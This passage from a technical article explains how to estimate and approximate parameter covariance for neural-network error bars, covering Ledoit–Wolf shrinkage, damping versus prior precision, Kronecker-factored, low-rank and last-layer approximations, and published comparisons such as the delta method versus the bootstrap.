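The raw matrix G is right on average but noisy. A multiple of the identity has little noise but leaves out the real differences between directions. A weighted average of the two can be more accurate than either. *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices* (Ledoit and Wolf, 2004) derives the best weight and gives a way to estimate it from the data.

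Write ‖A‖² for the sum of the squared entries of a P × P matrix A, divided by P. The recipe, applied to gradients, is:

1. Compute m = tr(G)/P, the average eigenvalue of G.
2. Compute d² = ‖G − mI‖², which measures how widely the eigenvalues of G spread around m.
3. Compute b² = (1/N²) Σᵢ ‖gᵢgᵢᵀ − G‖², and replace it with d² if it is larger than d². This estimates the expected squared error of G, by looking at how much the terms of the average differ from one another.
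4. Set a² = d² − b², the part of the spread that noise doesn't explain.
5. Return G* = (b²/d²)·m·I + (a²/d²)·G.

Let ρ be the weight on the identity, and now let a² and b² stand for the true values of those quantities. The average's squared error has a fixed part, ρ²a², because the identity has the wrong shape, and a random part with expected size (1 − ρ)²b², because G is noisy. Their sum is smallest at ρ = b²/(a² + b²). The expected spread d² equals a² + b², since noise adds to the real spread, so ρ = b²/d². Shrinking G with this weight reduces its expected squared error by a fraction ρ.

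The formula therefore minimises the expected value of ‖G* − true covariance‖² among weighted combinations of G and the identity, in the limit as N and P grow together. Ledoit and Wolf assume independent samples with mean zero, a bounded ratio P/N, bounded eighth moments, and a technical condition that limits how strongly products of uncorrelated variables depend on one another. They don't assume that the samples are Gaussian. In their simulations, the large-sample theory was already a good approximation with 20 samples and 20 variables. G* is always invertible, even when P exceeds N.

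For the two gradients above, m = 1.67, d² = 2.06 and b² = 1.75, so the identity gets a weight of 0.85. The variances along the three eigenvectors change from 0.14, 0.33 and, along v, either zero or infinity, to 0.26, 0.30 and 0.35. Two examples are far too few for the theory, but the calculation illustrates how the method pulls every direction most of the way to a common value.

### Later versions

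Chen, Wiesel and colleagues (2009), in *Shrinkage Algorithms for MMSE Covariance Estimation*, look for a better weight when samples are very few and also Gaussian with mean zero. Under those assumptions, the ideal weight has an exact formula that depends on the unknown covariance. They insert a guess, compute the weight, use the resulting matrix as the next guess, and prove that the sequence converges to

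ρ = [(1 − 2/P)·tr(G²) + tr(G)²] / [(N + 1 − 2/P)·(tr(G²) − tr(G)²/P)],

or to 1 if this is larger. They call the result oracle approximating shrinkage. With a single example, the Ledoit–Wolf weight is zero, because one term cannot differ from its own average, so the method returns G unchanged. The new weight is 1, a more sensible response to one example. In the example with two gradients it is also 1, and all three variances become 0.3.

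*Linear Shrinkage Estimation of Covariance Matrices Using Low-Complexity Cross-Validation* (2018) picks the weight by leaving out one sample at a time, which allows targets other than the identity.

All these methods move every eigenvalue the same fraction of the way towards the average. Ledoit and Wolf (2012), in *Nonlinear Shrinkage Estimation of Large-Dimensional Covariance Matrices*, point out that this helps most when P/N is large or the true eigenvalues are close together, and hardly at all when P/N is small or the eigenvalues are widely scattered. Their nonlinear method keeps the eigenvectors of G but corrects each eigenvalue separately. The ideal replacement for each eigenvalue is the true variance along its eigenvector, which they estimate by using the Marchenko–Pastur equation to infer the true spectrum from the sample eigenvalues. The 2012 theory covers only P below N. Later versions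 handle P above N, for matrices of up to about 10,000 rows, which is still small for a network.

### A good estimate of G can have a bad inverse

Shrinkage methods measure squared error in G, but error bars depend on the inverse of G. Overestimating an eigenvalue by 0.01 adds the same squared error whatever its true value. If the true value is 100, the mistake barely changes the parameter variance in that direction, but if it is 0.0001, the variance comes out about 100 times too small.

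Networks typically have a spectrum with a few steep directions and many flat ones. For example, let P = 2,000 and N = 1,000, with ten eigenvalues of 100 and the rest equal to 0.0001, and let the gradients be Gaussian. The average eigenvalue is 0.5, and the best weight on the identity is 0.011. Shrinkage then gives the directions that G misses an eigenvalue of 0.011 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0055. This is an excellent estimate by the squared-error criterion, but it is 55 times too large because the ten steep directions raise the average. As a result, the estimated variance of the parameters in the missed directions is 0.18, when the correct value is 10.

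Nonlinear shrinkage has the same problem if we invert its result. Suppose an eigenvector u of G lies halfway between a true direction with eigenvalue 100 and one with eigenvalue 1. The true gradient variance along u is 50.5, which is the ideal replacement eigenvalue, and its inverse is about 0.02. But the true inverse covariance along u is the average of 1/100 and 1/1, or 0.505, which is about 25 times larger. Inverting the ideal eigenvalue gives too small an answer unless u is a true eigenvector. Ledoit and Wolf therefore shrink the inverse eigenvalues separately when they want the inverse, and report markedly better results.

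Bodnar and colleagues also estimate the inverse directly, by combining G⁻¹ (or the pseudoinverse, if P exceeds N) with a target matrix. Their theory requires the true eigenvalues to be bounded away from zero. A network with an inactive hidden unit has some true eigenvalues of exactly zero, so the true inverse doesn't exist, and only a prior can give that unit's parameters a finite variance.

Gradients also depart widely from the Gaussian assumption. Suppose a yes/no classifier with 2,000 parameters and 1,000 training examples gives the observed label a probability of 0.999 on 990 examples and 0.5 on the other ten. Each well-fitted example then has a weight of 0.000001 in G, and each of the other ten has a weight of 0.25. If all the φ have the same length, those ten examples supply 99.96% of the trace of G, so G has practically ten directions instead of 1,000. If their φ are also perpendicular,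 the formula of Chen and colleagues gives a shrinkage weight of 0.011, as though all 1,000 examples had contributed. The Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage weight is 1, because step 3 compares the individual outer products, and almost all of them are close to zero. Ledoit–Wolf is therefore the safer of the two for gradients.

Neither method corrects for G shrinking toward zero when the network fits its training data. If every gradient shrinks by a factor of ten, G and m both shrink by a factor of 100, the weight stays the same, and the estimated variances grow by a factor of 100.

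### Prior precision, shrinkage and damping

Three different ideas are all implemented in code as adding a small number to the diagonal of a matrix. The table shows each as a change to N·G, where ρ and m are defined as above and ε is a damping constant added to G.

| Term | Matrix to invert | Purpose | How people choose its strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior precision | N·G + δI | Describe how large the parameters plausibly are | Weight decay, marginal likelihood or held-out data |
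| Shrinkage | (1 − ρ)·N·G + ρ·N·m·I | Reduce the sampling noise in G | A formula such as Ledoit–Wolf, or cross-validation |
| Damping | N·G + N·ε·I | Keep an optimiser's steps from becoming too long | Stable training and good accuracy |

Of the terms that can be added, only the prior precision δ is meant to be part of the posterior. The inverse of N·G + δI approximates the posterior covariance when G is close to the Hessian.

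The shrinkage row also has the form of a posterior, with the likelihood raised to the power 1 − ρ and a prior precision of ρNm. This precision depends on the size of the gradients and is unrelated to the plausible size of the weights. In the 2,000-parameter example it is 5.5, and it stays at 5.5 with ten times as many examples because ρ falls as N rises. Ledoit and Wolf offer a Bayesian interpretation, but its prior is on the covariance matrix, and they say that their estimate is not a posterior mean even for that matrix. If G is noisy and the parameters have a prior, it is reasonable to use both shrinkage and the prior by inverting N·G* + δI.

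Damping comes from optimisation. A second-order optimiser multiplies the gradient by an inverse curvature matrix, which produces enormous steps in flat directions unless it adds a constant ε first. Granziol and Baskerville (2020), in *A Random Matrix Theory Approach to Damping in Deep Learning*, show that this is shrinkage in disguise. For any eigenvalue λ,

1/(λ + ε) = β · 1/(βλ + 1 − β), with β = 1/(1 + ε).

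The fraction on the right is the inverse of a curvature matrix shrunk towards the identity. An optimiser can absorb the factor β in front into its learning rate, but a covariance has no learning rate. With ε = 1, the damped inverse is half the shrunk one, so an optimiser can compensate by doubling its learning rate, but the error bars would differ by a factor of √2.

A damping constant that works well in training can still be an arbitrary choice of prior. Granziol and Baskerville trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100 with a second-order optimiser and reached a validation accuracy of 65.0% with a damping of 0.1 and 64.8% with 0.01, using a different learning rate for each. Using those damping values to compute error bars with 50,000 training images would imply prior precisions of 5,000 and 500, and standard deviations of 0.014 and 0.045 in every parameter direction that the data doesn't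 constrain. The accuracies give no reason to prefer either prior. Adam's constant can't be converted to a prior precision in this way, because Adam adds it to the square root of the averaged squared gradients. Very heavy damping turns any estimate into a multiple of the identity.

Software that computes only the largest eigenvalues faces a related choice when it fills in the rest.

### Choosing the prior precision

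The simplest choice is to set δ = Nλ as before, where λ is the weight decay used in training. θ̂ is then the peak of the same posterior whose width we estimate. The digit classifier from the earlier delta-method example has 93,322 parameters and 60,000 training images, so G is zero in at least 33,322 directions. In each of them the standard deviation is 0.04, which comes entirely from the weight decay of 0.01. Practitioners usually pick the weight decay for accuracy, so it may poorly describe their beliefs about the weights.

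Marginal likelihood is an alternative that uses the training data. It is the probability of the labels averaged over all parameter values under the prior, and we choose the δ that makes it largest. For a linear model with Gaussian noise, let s₁, …, s_P be the eigenvalues of N·H. Antorán and colleagues use an update due to MacKay:

δ = γ/‖θ̂‖², where γ = Σⱼ sⱼ/(sⱼ + δ).

Each term of γ is near 1 if the data determine that direction and near 0 if the prior does, so γ is roughly the number of directions that the data determine. If the true parameters come from a prior with precision δ, the expected value of ‖θ̂‖² is exactly γ/δ, so the rule chooses δ to make this expected value match the observed ‖θ̂‖². For eigenvalues 0, 1, 9 and 99 and δ = 1, γ = 0 + 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.99 = 2.39. If ‖θ̂‖² is 4.78, the next δ is 0.5, and we refit and repeat until δ stops changing.

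On a small regression problem, Antorán and colleagues began with a prior that gave prediction error bars wider than the spread of the targets, and the updates narrowed them to a sensible width. But the rule fails for networks with normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs so that multiplying the preceding weights by a constant leaves the output unchanged. The size of those weights is therefore arbitrary, and so is a δ based on it. Antorán and colleagues fix this by making each parameter's prior precision proportional to its diagonal entry in the curvature matrix, which cancels the arbitrary scale.

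A third way to choose δ is to try several values and keep the one that gives held-out labels the highest probability. This tests the predictions directly, and Gibson and colleagues tuned Ribbon in a similar way. But held-out inputs usually come from the same source as the training inputs, so they provide little information about the variance in directions that matter only for unfamiliar inputs, where the choice of δ has the most influence.

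### Ridge regression

Linear regression with a Gaussian prior, known as ridge regression, has an exact posterior that shows what the prior does. If the noise has variance 1 and the prior has precision δ, the posterior variance in a direction with summed curvature s is 1/(s + δ).

The fitted value in that direction is the true value times s/(s + δ), plus noise with variance s/(s + δ)². The sandwich estimates this variance, which is the sampling variance with the inputs held fixed, apart from the usual bias of using residuals. The prior also biases the fit towards zero by δ/(s + δ) times the true value. Averaged over the prior, where the true value has variance 1/δ, the squared bias is δ/(s + δ)². The table uses δ = 1.

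| Curvature s | Posterior variance | Sampling variance | Average squared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

The last two columns add up to the posterior variance, because s/(s + δ)² + δ/(s + δ)² = 1/(s + δ). Where the data are plentiful, nearly all of the uncertainty is sampling variance, so the posterior and the sandwich nearly agree. Where there are no data, the fit is always zero, so all of the error is bias. The sandwich variance is then zero, while the posterior variance is 1/δ.

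A sandwich variance of zero can therefore correctly describe the scatter of the fit, but it is dangerous to read it as certainty about the parameter. It can also understate the scatter. If no example's gradient has a component along some direction only because the sample is small, redrawing the inputs would sometimes give a gradient that does, and the fit would move, but the sandwich computed from the present sample is still zero in that direction.

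### Inverting a small matrix instead of a large one

The added term also makes the computation cheaper when N is below P. Let J be the N × P matrix whose rows are the per-example gradients, so N·G = JᵀJ, and let K = JJᵀ, the N × N matrix of dot products between gradients. The Woodbury identity gives

(JᵀJ + δI)⁻¹ = (1/δ)·[I − Jᵀ(K + δI)⁻¹J].

Multiplying the bracket by JᵀJ + δI verifies the identity. Since (JᵀJ + δI)Jᵀ = Jᵀ(K + δI), the product is JᵀJ + δI − JᵀJ = δI, as required. The right-hand side requires inverting only an N × N matrix.

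For a prediction with gradient φ, let k = Jφ be the dot products of φ with the training gradients. The variance is

(1/δ)·[φᵀφ − kᵀ(K + δI)⁻¹k].

The predictive variance is the prior variance φᵀφ/δ minus the reduction due to the training examples. An input whose φ is perpendicular to every training gradient has k = 0, so it keeps the full prior variance.

In the example with three parameters and two gradients, K has 5 on the diagonal and 2 off it. With δ = 1, the inverse of K + I has 6/32 on the diagonal and −2/32 off it. For θ₃ alone, φ = (0, 0, 1) and k = (0, 1), so the variance is 1 − 6/32 = 0.8125, which matches the earlier table.

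For the classifier with 11 million parameters and 50,000 images, K takes 10 gigabytes in single precision, while the P × P matrix would take 484 terabytes. Storing the gradients would take 2.2 terabytes, so a program would have to compute K in blocks and recompute gradients as needed. The Gauss–Newton version of K has a row for every output of every example, which makes it 100 times larger on each side. Antorán and colleagues use the same kind of switch to a smaller system for image reconstruction, and note that it is worthwhile when the number of examples times the number of outputs is below P. The Ledoit–Wolf formula can also be computed from K alone, since tr(G) = tr(K)/N, tr(G²) = tr(K²)/N², and the squared lengths of the gradients are the diagonal entries of K.

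The identity can be numerically inaccurate when δ is tiny, because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers and divides by δ. For the prediction with φ = g₁, the true variance approaches 1 as δ goes to zero. With δ = 10⁻⁸, the bracket is the difference between 5 and a number that agrees with it to eight digits. Single precision carries only about seven digits, so the rounding error after dividing by δ can be around 30. Double precision or a larger δ avoids the problem.

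## How are the estimates computed for real networks, and do they agree?

With P parameters, the matrices G, H and Σ each have P² entries, and inverting one of them takes on the order of P³ operations. For the digit classifier with 93,322 parameters, one such matrix takes up 35 gigabytes in single precision, which fits in a large machine's memory. For a network with a billion parameters, it takes up four exabytes, and a computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second would need about 30 years to invert it.

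Software for real networks therefore keeps only part of the matrix. The table shows what this requires for the digit classifier, with a subnetwork of 5,000 parameters and ten directions as example sizes.

| Approximation | Numbers stored | Operations to invert | Correlations discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | 8.7 billion | 8 × 10¹⁴ | None |
| Diagonal | 93,322 | 9 × 10⁴ | All |
| Kronecker-factored | 0.77 million | 4 × 10⁸ | Between layers, and some within each layer |
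| Last layer only (650 parameters) | 0.42 million | 3 × 10⁸ | All that involve earlier layers |
| Subnetwork of 5,000 parameters | 25 million | 10¹¹ | All that involve the other 88,322 parameters |
| Diagonal plus ten directions | 1.0 million | 10⁷ | All outside the ten directions |

### Per-example gradients without a loop

Estimates based on G need the gradient for each example, which standard software doesn't return. In a dense layer, the gradient for the weight from input k to output j is bⱼaₖ, where a is the vector of the layer's inputs for one example and b is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. Training already computes a and b for every example in a batch, so the software only has to keep them.

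We can often compute what we need from a and b without forming the individual gradients. The sum over examples of the squared gradients is Σ bⱼ²aₖ², which takes one matrix multiplication after squaring the entries of both arrays. The dot product of two examples' gradients within the layer is (a·a′)(b·b′), which gives the N × N matrix K of the previous section. Convolutional layers reuse the same weights at many positions, so each gradient is a sum of such products and the shortcuts need more care. Mishkin, Kunstner and colleagues (2018) had to restrict the experiments in *SLANG* to feed-forward networks because the common libraries didn't supply individual gradients. Add-on packages such as BackPACK now do.

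### Diagonal and Kronecker-factored matrices

The diagonal estimate of a parameter's variance is 1/(N·Gⱼⱼ + δ), where Gⱼⱼ is the average squared gradient of parameter j. This is the variance the parameter would have if we knew all the other parameters exactly, so it is never larger than the variance from the full matrix. For Price-Whelan's straight line, the diagonal estimate gives standard deviations of 0.0096 for the slope and 0.080 for the intercept, each about a third of the correct value.

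The diagonal estimate can overstate or understate the uncertainty of predictions. At x = 8, among the data, it gives a standard deviation of 0.11 instead of 0.08, and at x = 20 it gives 0.21 instead of 0.35.

Kronecker factoring, described in *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021), keeps one block of the matrix for each layer and ignores correlations between layers. The exact block for a layer is the average over examples of aaᵀ ⊗ bbᵀ, where the Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. The approximation averages aaᵀ and bbᵀ separately and takes the Kronecker product of the two averages. In the digit classifier, the exact block for a dense layer with 576 inputs and 64 outputs has 1.4 billion entries, while the two factors together have 336,000. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, so we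 only need to invert the two small matrices.

Averaging separately is exact only if the products of inputs are uncorrelated with the products of derivatives. In the earlier example of a line fitted to a curve, the residuals were largest at extreme inputs, and the slope's entry in G was 3.5. The Kronecker approximation multiplies the mean squared input, 1, by the mean squared residual, 1.5, and gets 1.5 instead. A sandwich built from it would give the slope a standard deviation of 0.039 instead of 0.059, because the approximation ignores how the size of the residual depends on the input. That dependence was the reason to prefer the sandwich in that example.

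Adding the prior precision δI to a Kronecker product generally gives a matrix that is no longer a Kronecker product. A common shortcut keeps the product form by adding √δ to the diagonal of each factor instead, but this introduces a further error. Suppose δ = 1 and, in some direction, one factor has eigenvalue 100 and the other has eigenvalue 0. The data provide no curvature there, so the precision should be 1, but the shortcut gives (100 + 1) × (0 + 1) = 101. This makes the standard deviation about ten times too small. Daxberger and colleagues point to an exact alternative that uses the eigenvectors of the two factors.

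### Treating most parameters as known

The last-layer estimate treats only the final layer's weights as uncertain and keeps the earlier layers at their fitted values. The network's raw outputs are linear in the final layer's weights, so the delta method is exact for those outputs, and for common losses the layer's Hessian equals its Gauss–Newton matrix. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) describes this estimate as the practical substitute for the full matrix, which doesn't fit in memory for networks that predict the energies of atomic structures.

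Holding some parameters fixed never widens a prediction's error bar if the curvature matrix and the prior stay the same. If we treat the intercept of Price-Whelan's line as known, the standard deviation of the prediction at x = 20 falls from 0.35 to 0.19. If we hold a network's earlier layers fixed, an unfamiliar input gets a narrow error bar whenever those layers map it close to the training examples, even if their parameters are poorly determined.

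A subnetwork estimate picks S parameters from anywhere in the network and stores their full S × S matrix. Finding the best set of S parameters is infeasible, because the value of including one depends on which others are in the set. The usual method treats parameters as independent and takes those with the largest variances under the diagonal estimate. It can therefore miss a parameter whose variance is large only because changes in another parameter can offset changes in it.

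### Low rank plus diagonal

SLANG approximates the precision matrix Σ⁻¹ as UUᵀ + D, where U has P rows and a small number L of columns, and D is diagonal. It is a variational method, so it does not measure the covariance after training. Instead, it adjusts the mean and covariance of a Gaussian during training to bring it close to the posterior. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw parameters from the current Gaussian.
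2. Compute the per-example gradients for a batch of M examples at those parameters.
3. Mix the outer products of these gradients into the old UUᵀ, which gives a matrix of rank at most L + M.
4. Keep the L leading eigenvectors as the new U.
5. Add to D whatever the fourth step removed from the diagonal.
6. Use the new matrix to update the mean.

With one parameter draw per step, time per step grows as P·L² + P·L·M and memory as P·L + P·M, so both are linear in P. The fifth step ensures that only off-diagonal entries are lost.

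Mishkin and colleagues checked the method on logistic regression, where they could compute the best possible Gaussian. One task was to tell handwritten 3s from 5s in 256-pixel images. The best diagonal Gaussian greatly underestimated the variances. SLANG's divergence from the best Gaussian was about a fifth of the diagonal Gaussian's with L = 1 and about a sixteenth with L = 10. The log-loss on test images differed little, at 0.138 for the diagonal Gaussian, 0.131 for SLANG with L = 10 and 0.130 for the best Gaussian.

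On the breast-cancer data, SLANG with rank L = 10 had a divergence of 0.638, compared with 0.637 for a full matrix that used gradient outer products and 0.002 for a full matrix that used the Hessian. Almost all of SLANG's remaining error therefore came from using gradient outer products in place of the Hessian, so a higher rank would have helped very little.

### The laplace library

Daxberger and colleagues built these substitutes into `laplace`, a PyTorch library that adds error bars to a trained network's predictions. The user chooses which parameters to treat as uncertain, the structure of the matrix, how to set the prior precision, and how to turn the parameter covariance into predictions. The default is a Kronecker-factored Gauss–Newton matrix for the last layer only. The first version didn't support subnetworks.

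Daxberger and colleagues compared most combinations of these options on image classification. Diagonal matrices did significantly worse than Kronecker-factored ones. For networks that were already trained, estimating uncertainty for only the last layer usually did better than estimating it for all layers, and it added almost nothing to the running time. This is surprising because the last-layer estimate ignores uncertainty in the other layers. The researchers attribute the result to the all-layer version underfitting.

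G tended to do better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, while the Gauss–Newton matrix tended to score better on familiar ones. The variant that held up best when the data changed used a full G for the last layer. On unfamiliar images, it lowered the average confidence of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 76% to 56%, while the default lowered it only to 69%. However, the score for separating familiar from unfamiliar images hardly changed, from 92.1 without error bars to 92.2 with the default and 92.4 with G. The choice of matrix therefore affected the size of the uncertainty much more than how it ranked the images. We would expect G to give wider error bars on a network that fits its training data well, so the drop in confidence may be a useful side effect of the shrinking gradients described earlier.

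### Three estimates for two networks

In *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Classification by the Delta Method*, Geir Nilsen and three co-authors computed all three estimates for two networks, the MNIST digit classifier and a CIFAR-10 classifier with 122,570 parameters. They trained both with a weight decay λ of 0.01 and reached test accuracies of 98% on MNIST and 69% on CIFAR-10.

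They computed only the K largest eigenvalues of each matrix and their eigenvectors, with K = 1,500 for MNIST and 2,500 for CIFAR-10. For H they used the Lanczos iteration, which finds the leading eigenvalues by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. Each multiplication takes a forward and backward pass through the data and doesn't require forming H. For G they used the N × P matrix J of per-example gradients, whose singular vectors are the eigenvectors of G. An incremental singular value decomposition processes J one batch at a time and keeps only the leading K vectors. For the digit classifier, 1,500 eigenvectors take up 0.56 gigabytes, compared with 35 gigabytes for the full matrix.

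Weight decay adds λI, with λ = 0.01, which raises every eigenvalue by 0.01. The eigenvalues beyond the first K should therefore lie between λ and the K-th eigenvalue. Nilsen's group gave them all one value, whose reciprocal is halfway between the reciprocals of these two limits. For example, if the K-th eigenvalue is 0.012, the reciprocals of the limits are 83 and 100, and the chosen reciprocal is 92, with an error of at most about 8. The eigenvectors for the remaining eigenvalues aren't needed, because the sum of their outer products is the identity minus the same sum for the first K.

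Nilsen's group trained the MNIST network 16 times from different random starts and each time computed the 1,500 largest and 1,500 smallest eigenvalues of G and of the Hessian H. The largest eigenvalues of both matrices and the smallest eigenvalues of G barely changed between runs. The smallest eigenvalues of H varied greatly, and some were negative even after the group added 0.01. The number of negative eigenvalues also changed from run to run. A negative eigenvalue means that the network isn't at a minimum, and the formula would give a negative variance. Nilsen's group treated these eigenvalues as noise and replaced them with the same filled-in value, near λ.

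They then compared the standard deviations of the predicted class probabilities across all images and classes. Each slope in the table is the factor that converts the first estimate's standard deviation into the second's, with the squared correlation in brackets. All the intercepts were zero.

| Images | Laplace to gradient covariance | Laplace to sandwich | Gradient covariance to sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|
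| MNIST, training | 1.206 (0.997) | 0.923 (0.998) | 0.761 (0.990) |
| MNIST, test | 1.219 (0.998) | 0.915 (0.999) | 0.748 (0.995) |
| CIFAR-10, training | 1.062 (0.999) | 1.017 (0.999) | 0.956 (0.997) |
| CIFAR-10, test | 1.066 (1.000) | 1.014 (1.000) | 0.950 (0.998) |

The three estimates rank the predictions almost identically, but their sizes differ. On the MNIST test images, the gradient-covariance error bars are 22% wider than the Laplace ones, and the sandwich error bars are 8% narrower than Laplace. The sandwich variance is 56% of the gradient-covariance variance. We would expect this from an underconfident classifier, whose labels scatter less than its predictions imply, and strong weight decay tends to produce underconfidence.

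On CIFAR-10, both alternatives are slightly wider than the Laplace estimate. This would be impossible with a single parameter, where the gradient-covariance and sandwich variances multiply to the square of the Laplace variance. With many parameters, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality guarantees only that their product is at least that square. The slopes are consistent with this, since their products are 1.219 × 0.915 = 1.12 and 1.066 × 1.014 = 1.08, both above 1.

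### How much the agreement proves

The high correlations are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear, because all three estimates use the same prediction gradient φ. For a class probability p, this gradient contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.001 at p = 0.999. Most of the variation in the error bars across images probably comes from this factor, which would also appear in error bars computed with a covariance proportional to the identity.

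The fill-in rule also makes the estimates from G and H agree to some extent. In the digit classifier, it gave 91,822 of the 93,322 directions nearly the same value in both matrices, including those where H had negative eigenvalues. This matters little for training and test images, because their gradients φ had almost no component in those directions, but it matters for images unlike the training data. For one such image, an estimate that ignored the filled-in directions was still rising at K = 1,500, whereas the estimate that included them settled at about K = 600 and gave the image a higher uncertainty than any training image.

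The comparison includes no independent measure of the correct size, so we can't tell from the slopes which estimate is right. The experiments also covered only strong weight decay. The digit classifier's prior precision of 600 hides much of the difference between G and H. With a much smaller λ, the estimates would depend more on the small eigenvalues, where G and H disagree most.

Nilsen's group also added λI to the middle matrix of the sandwich, as well as to the two outer ones. The penalty is the same for every dataset, so it adds nothing to the variation of the training gradient and doesn't belong there. Suppose that in some direction G and H both equal s before weight decay. The correct sandwich variance is s/(N(s + λ)²). With λ in the middle it becomes

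(s + λ)/(N(s + λ)²) = 1/(N(s + λ)),

which is the Laplace variance. The two estimates are therefore identical whenever G = H, whatever the weight decay, although the sampling spread and the posterior spread really do differ in a regularised direction. For s = 0, the modified sandwich gives the digit classifier the prior's standard deviation of 0.041 instead of zero. For s = 0.01, it gives 0.029 instead of 0.020.

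For familiar images, using the correct middle matrix would probably change the slopes little, since φ has only a small component in these directions. For unfamiliar images, the modified version gives the safer error bar because it includes the prior's uncertainty, but it no longer describes how the fit varies over repeated datasets.

### Comparison with the bootstrap

*A Comparison of the Delta Method and the Bootstrap* (Nilsen, Munthe-Kaas and colleagues, 2021) later compared the gradient-covariance estimate with an outside reference, the spread of predictions from 100 networks trained on resampled versions of each dataset. It used the same two architectures and left out the other two estimates because the earlier correlations were so high.

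The squared correlation was 0.94 on MNIST and 0.90 on CIFAR-10, again with zero intercepts. The gradient-covariance error bars were too wide on MNIST and too narrow on CIFAR-10. The bootstrap estimates the sampling spread, so the MNIST result is consistent with the earlier table, where the sandwich estimate was also narrower than the gradient-covariance estimate.

Nilsen and colleagues ran the bootstrap both with a new random start for each network and with the same start for all. New starts gave larger uncertainty estimates because the networks could reach different minima. When they repeated the gradient-covariance estimate on 16 separately trained networks, the match with the bootstrap varied much more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. They attribute this to minima of different shapes, which an estimate around one minimum can't capture. So part of the mismatch on CIFAR-10 comes from training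 variability, which the comparison can't separate from errors in the covariance.

About 50 bootstrap networks were enough for stable results. On MNIST, training them and computing the spreads took 4 hours and 9 minutes, while the gradient-covariance estimate took 54 minutes with K = 600. On CIFAR-10, the bootstrap took 7 hours and 38 minutes, and the gradient-covariance estimate took 1 hour and 19 minutes with K = 1,000.

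### Reusing the optimiser's squared gradients

Schmitt and colleagues give an even cheaper recipe. For a quantity with gradient φ, they estimate the variance as

(1/N)·Σⱼ φⱼ²/(νⱼ + ε),

where νⱼ is Adam's running average of the squared batch gradient of parameter j, and ε is a small constant for stability. This is a diagonal gradient-covariance estimate, and each error bar costs about one gradient computation.

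The algorithm omits a correction for the batch size. It sums the losses in a batch of M examples instead of averaging them. When the full gradient is close to zero and M is much smaller than N, the expected square of a summed gradient is M times the average squared per-example gradient. The estimated variance is therefore M times too small, and we have to multiply it by M. With M = 32, the uncorrected error bars are 5.7 times too narrow. If the training code averages the losses, the variance is M times too large, as in the minibatch calculation earlier, and we have to divide it by M. The algorithm's example loss, ½(f − y)², also assumes a noise variance of 1.

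They tested diagonal estimates on GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind that predicts the global weather six hours ahead and runs repeatedly to forecast up to ten days. To save computation, they retrained it on a 4-degree grid instead of a 0.25-degree one, with half the layers and half the width. They also trained a convolutional network for the same task. They derived 126 quantities from each network's forecasts, such as rainfall over an area and the cube of the wind speed, which governs the power of a wind turbine. The training data ran from 1979 to 2013, and the final tests used data from 2018 to 2021.

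The other methods tested were an ensemble of ten separately trained networks and dropout, which switches off random units and measures how much the output changes over ten runs. Ensembles scored best on average. The diagonal estimate came close and needed the least computation, because it takes one gradient per error bar instead of ten runs of the network. The GraphCast comparison was somewhat unfair to dropout, because Schmitt and colleagues had trained the network without it and switched it on only for the test.

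None of the three scoring rules tests the size of the error bars. One removes the most uncertain forecasts first and tracks how quickly the average error falls, and another correlates the error bars with the errors. Multiplying every error bar by ten leaves both scores unchanged. The third is a likelihood, but it first fits a scale factor on data from 2014 to 2017, so the missing factor M would not have affected any of the results. Schmitt and colleagues also chose ε separately for each quantity from a range between 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁹. At the upper end, ε is much larger than νⱼ and the estimate becomes a multiple of the squared length of φ, so good scores don't necessarily reflect information in the squared gradients. They improved the scores further by fitting one scale factor for each block of parameters, which suggests that the diagonal estimate gets the relative uncertainties of different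 layers wrong.

### How much does the structure matter?

In principle, a very small matrix can be enough. For a single prediction with gradient φ, letting the parameters vary only along Σφ gives exactly the full variance φᵀΣφ, so n predictions need at most n directions. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation*, by Josua Faller and Jörg Martin, derives the best subspace of a given size for a set of inputs, and finds that it can closely match the full Gauss–Newton Laplace estimate with under 1% as many dimensions as parameters. But finding the best subspace requires the full covariance. The paper gives a computable approximation, which in many cases did better than picking individual parameters. Subnetworks may need tens of thousands of parameters because the directions that matter are combinations of many weights, which a subset of single weights represents badly.

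A low-rank method must also assign a variance to the directions it leaves out. Inverting only the computed eigenvalues sets that variance to zero, as the pseudoinverse does. *Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra* (Fifen, Karambal and Hennig, 2026) corrects this for the Lanczos iteration. It accounts exactly for the coupling between the explored and unexplored directions, and gives the remaining directions one shared variance. Nilsen's group had taken the midpoint between two limits, whereas Fifen and colleagues estimate the average by running short Lanczos iterations from random vectors within the unexplored part. On an image classifier with 11,878 parameters, small enough to compute the full Laplace estimate, the corrected version matched that estimate's log-loss and calibration to within the standard errors. They also ran it on a network with about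 673,000 parameters. A single shared variance works best when the remaining eigenvalues are close together, so the correction is harder when weight decay is weak.

Computing the estimates is less of a problem when a method trains few parameters. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) adapts a pretrained network by training one r × r matrix per layer, so a diagonal covariance needs only r² numbers per layer. The paper also presents a Kronecker-factored version, which needs slightly more resources but keeps correlations within each layer and a limited set between layers.

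Grünefeld and colleagues argue that the structure of the covariance matters far less than expected. They cite a benchmark by Daxberger and colleagues, which they say shows that diagonal and last-layer estimates often match or beat more faithful ones. The benchmark supports this for last-layer estimates, but diagonal ones did significantly worse, and Daxberger and colleagues advise against them. The claim is more plausible for rankings and average predictive scores than for the covariance itself. In the SLANG experiment with handwritten 3s and 5s, replacing the best diagonal Gaussian with the best full one improved the test log-loss by only 6%, even though the diagonal Gaussian's variances were far too small.

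## Is the loss quadratic near its minimum?

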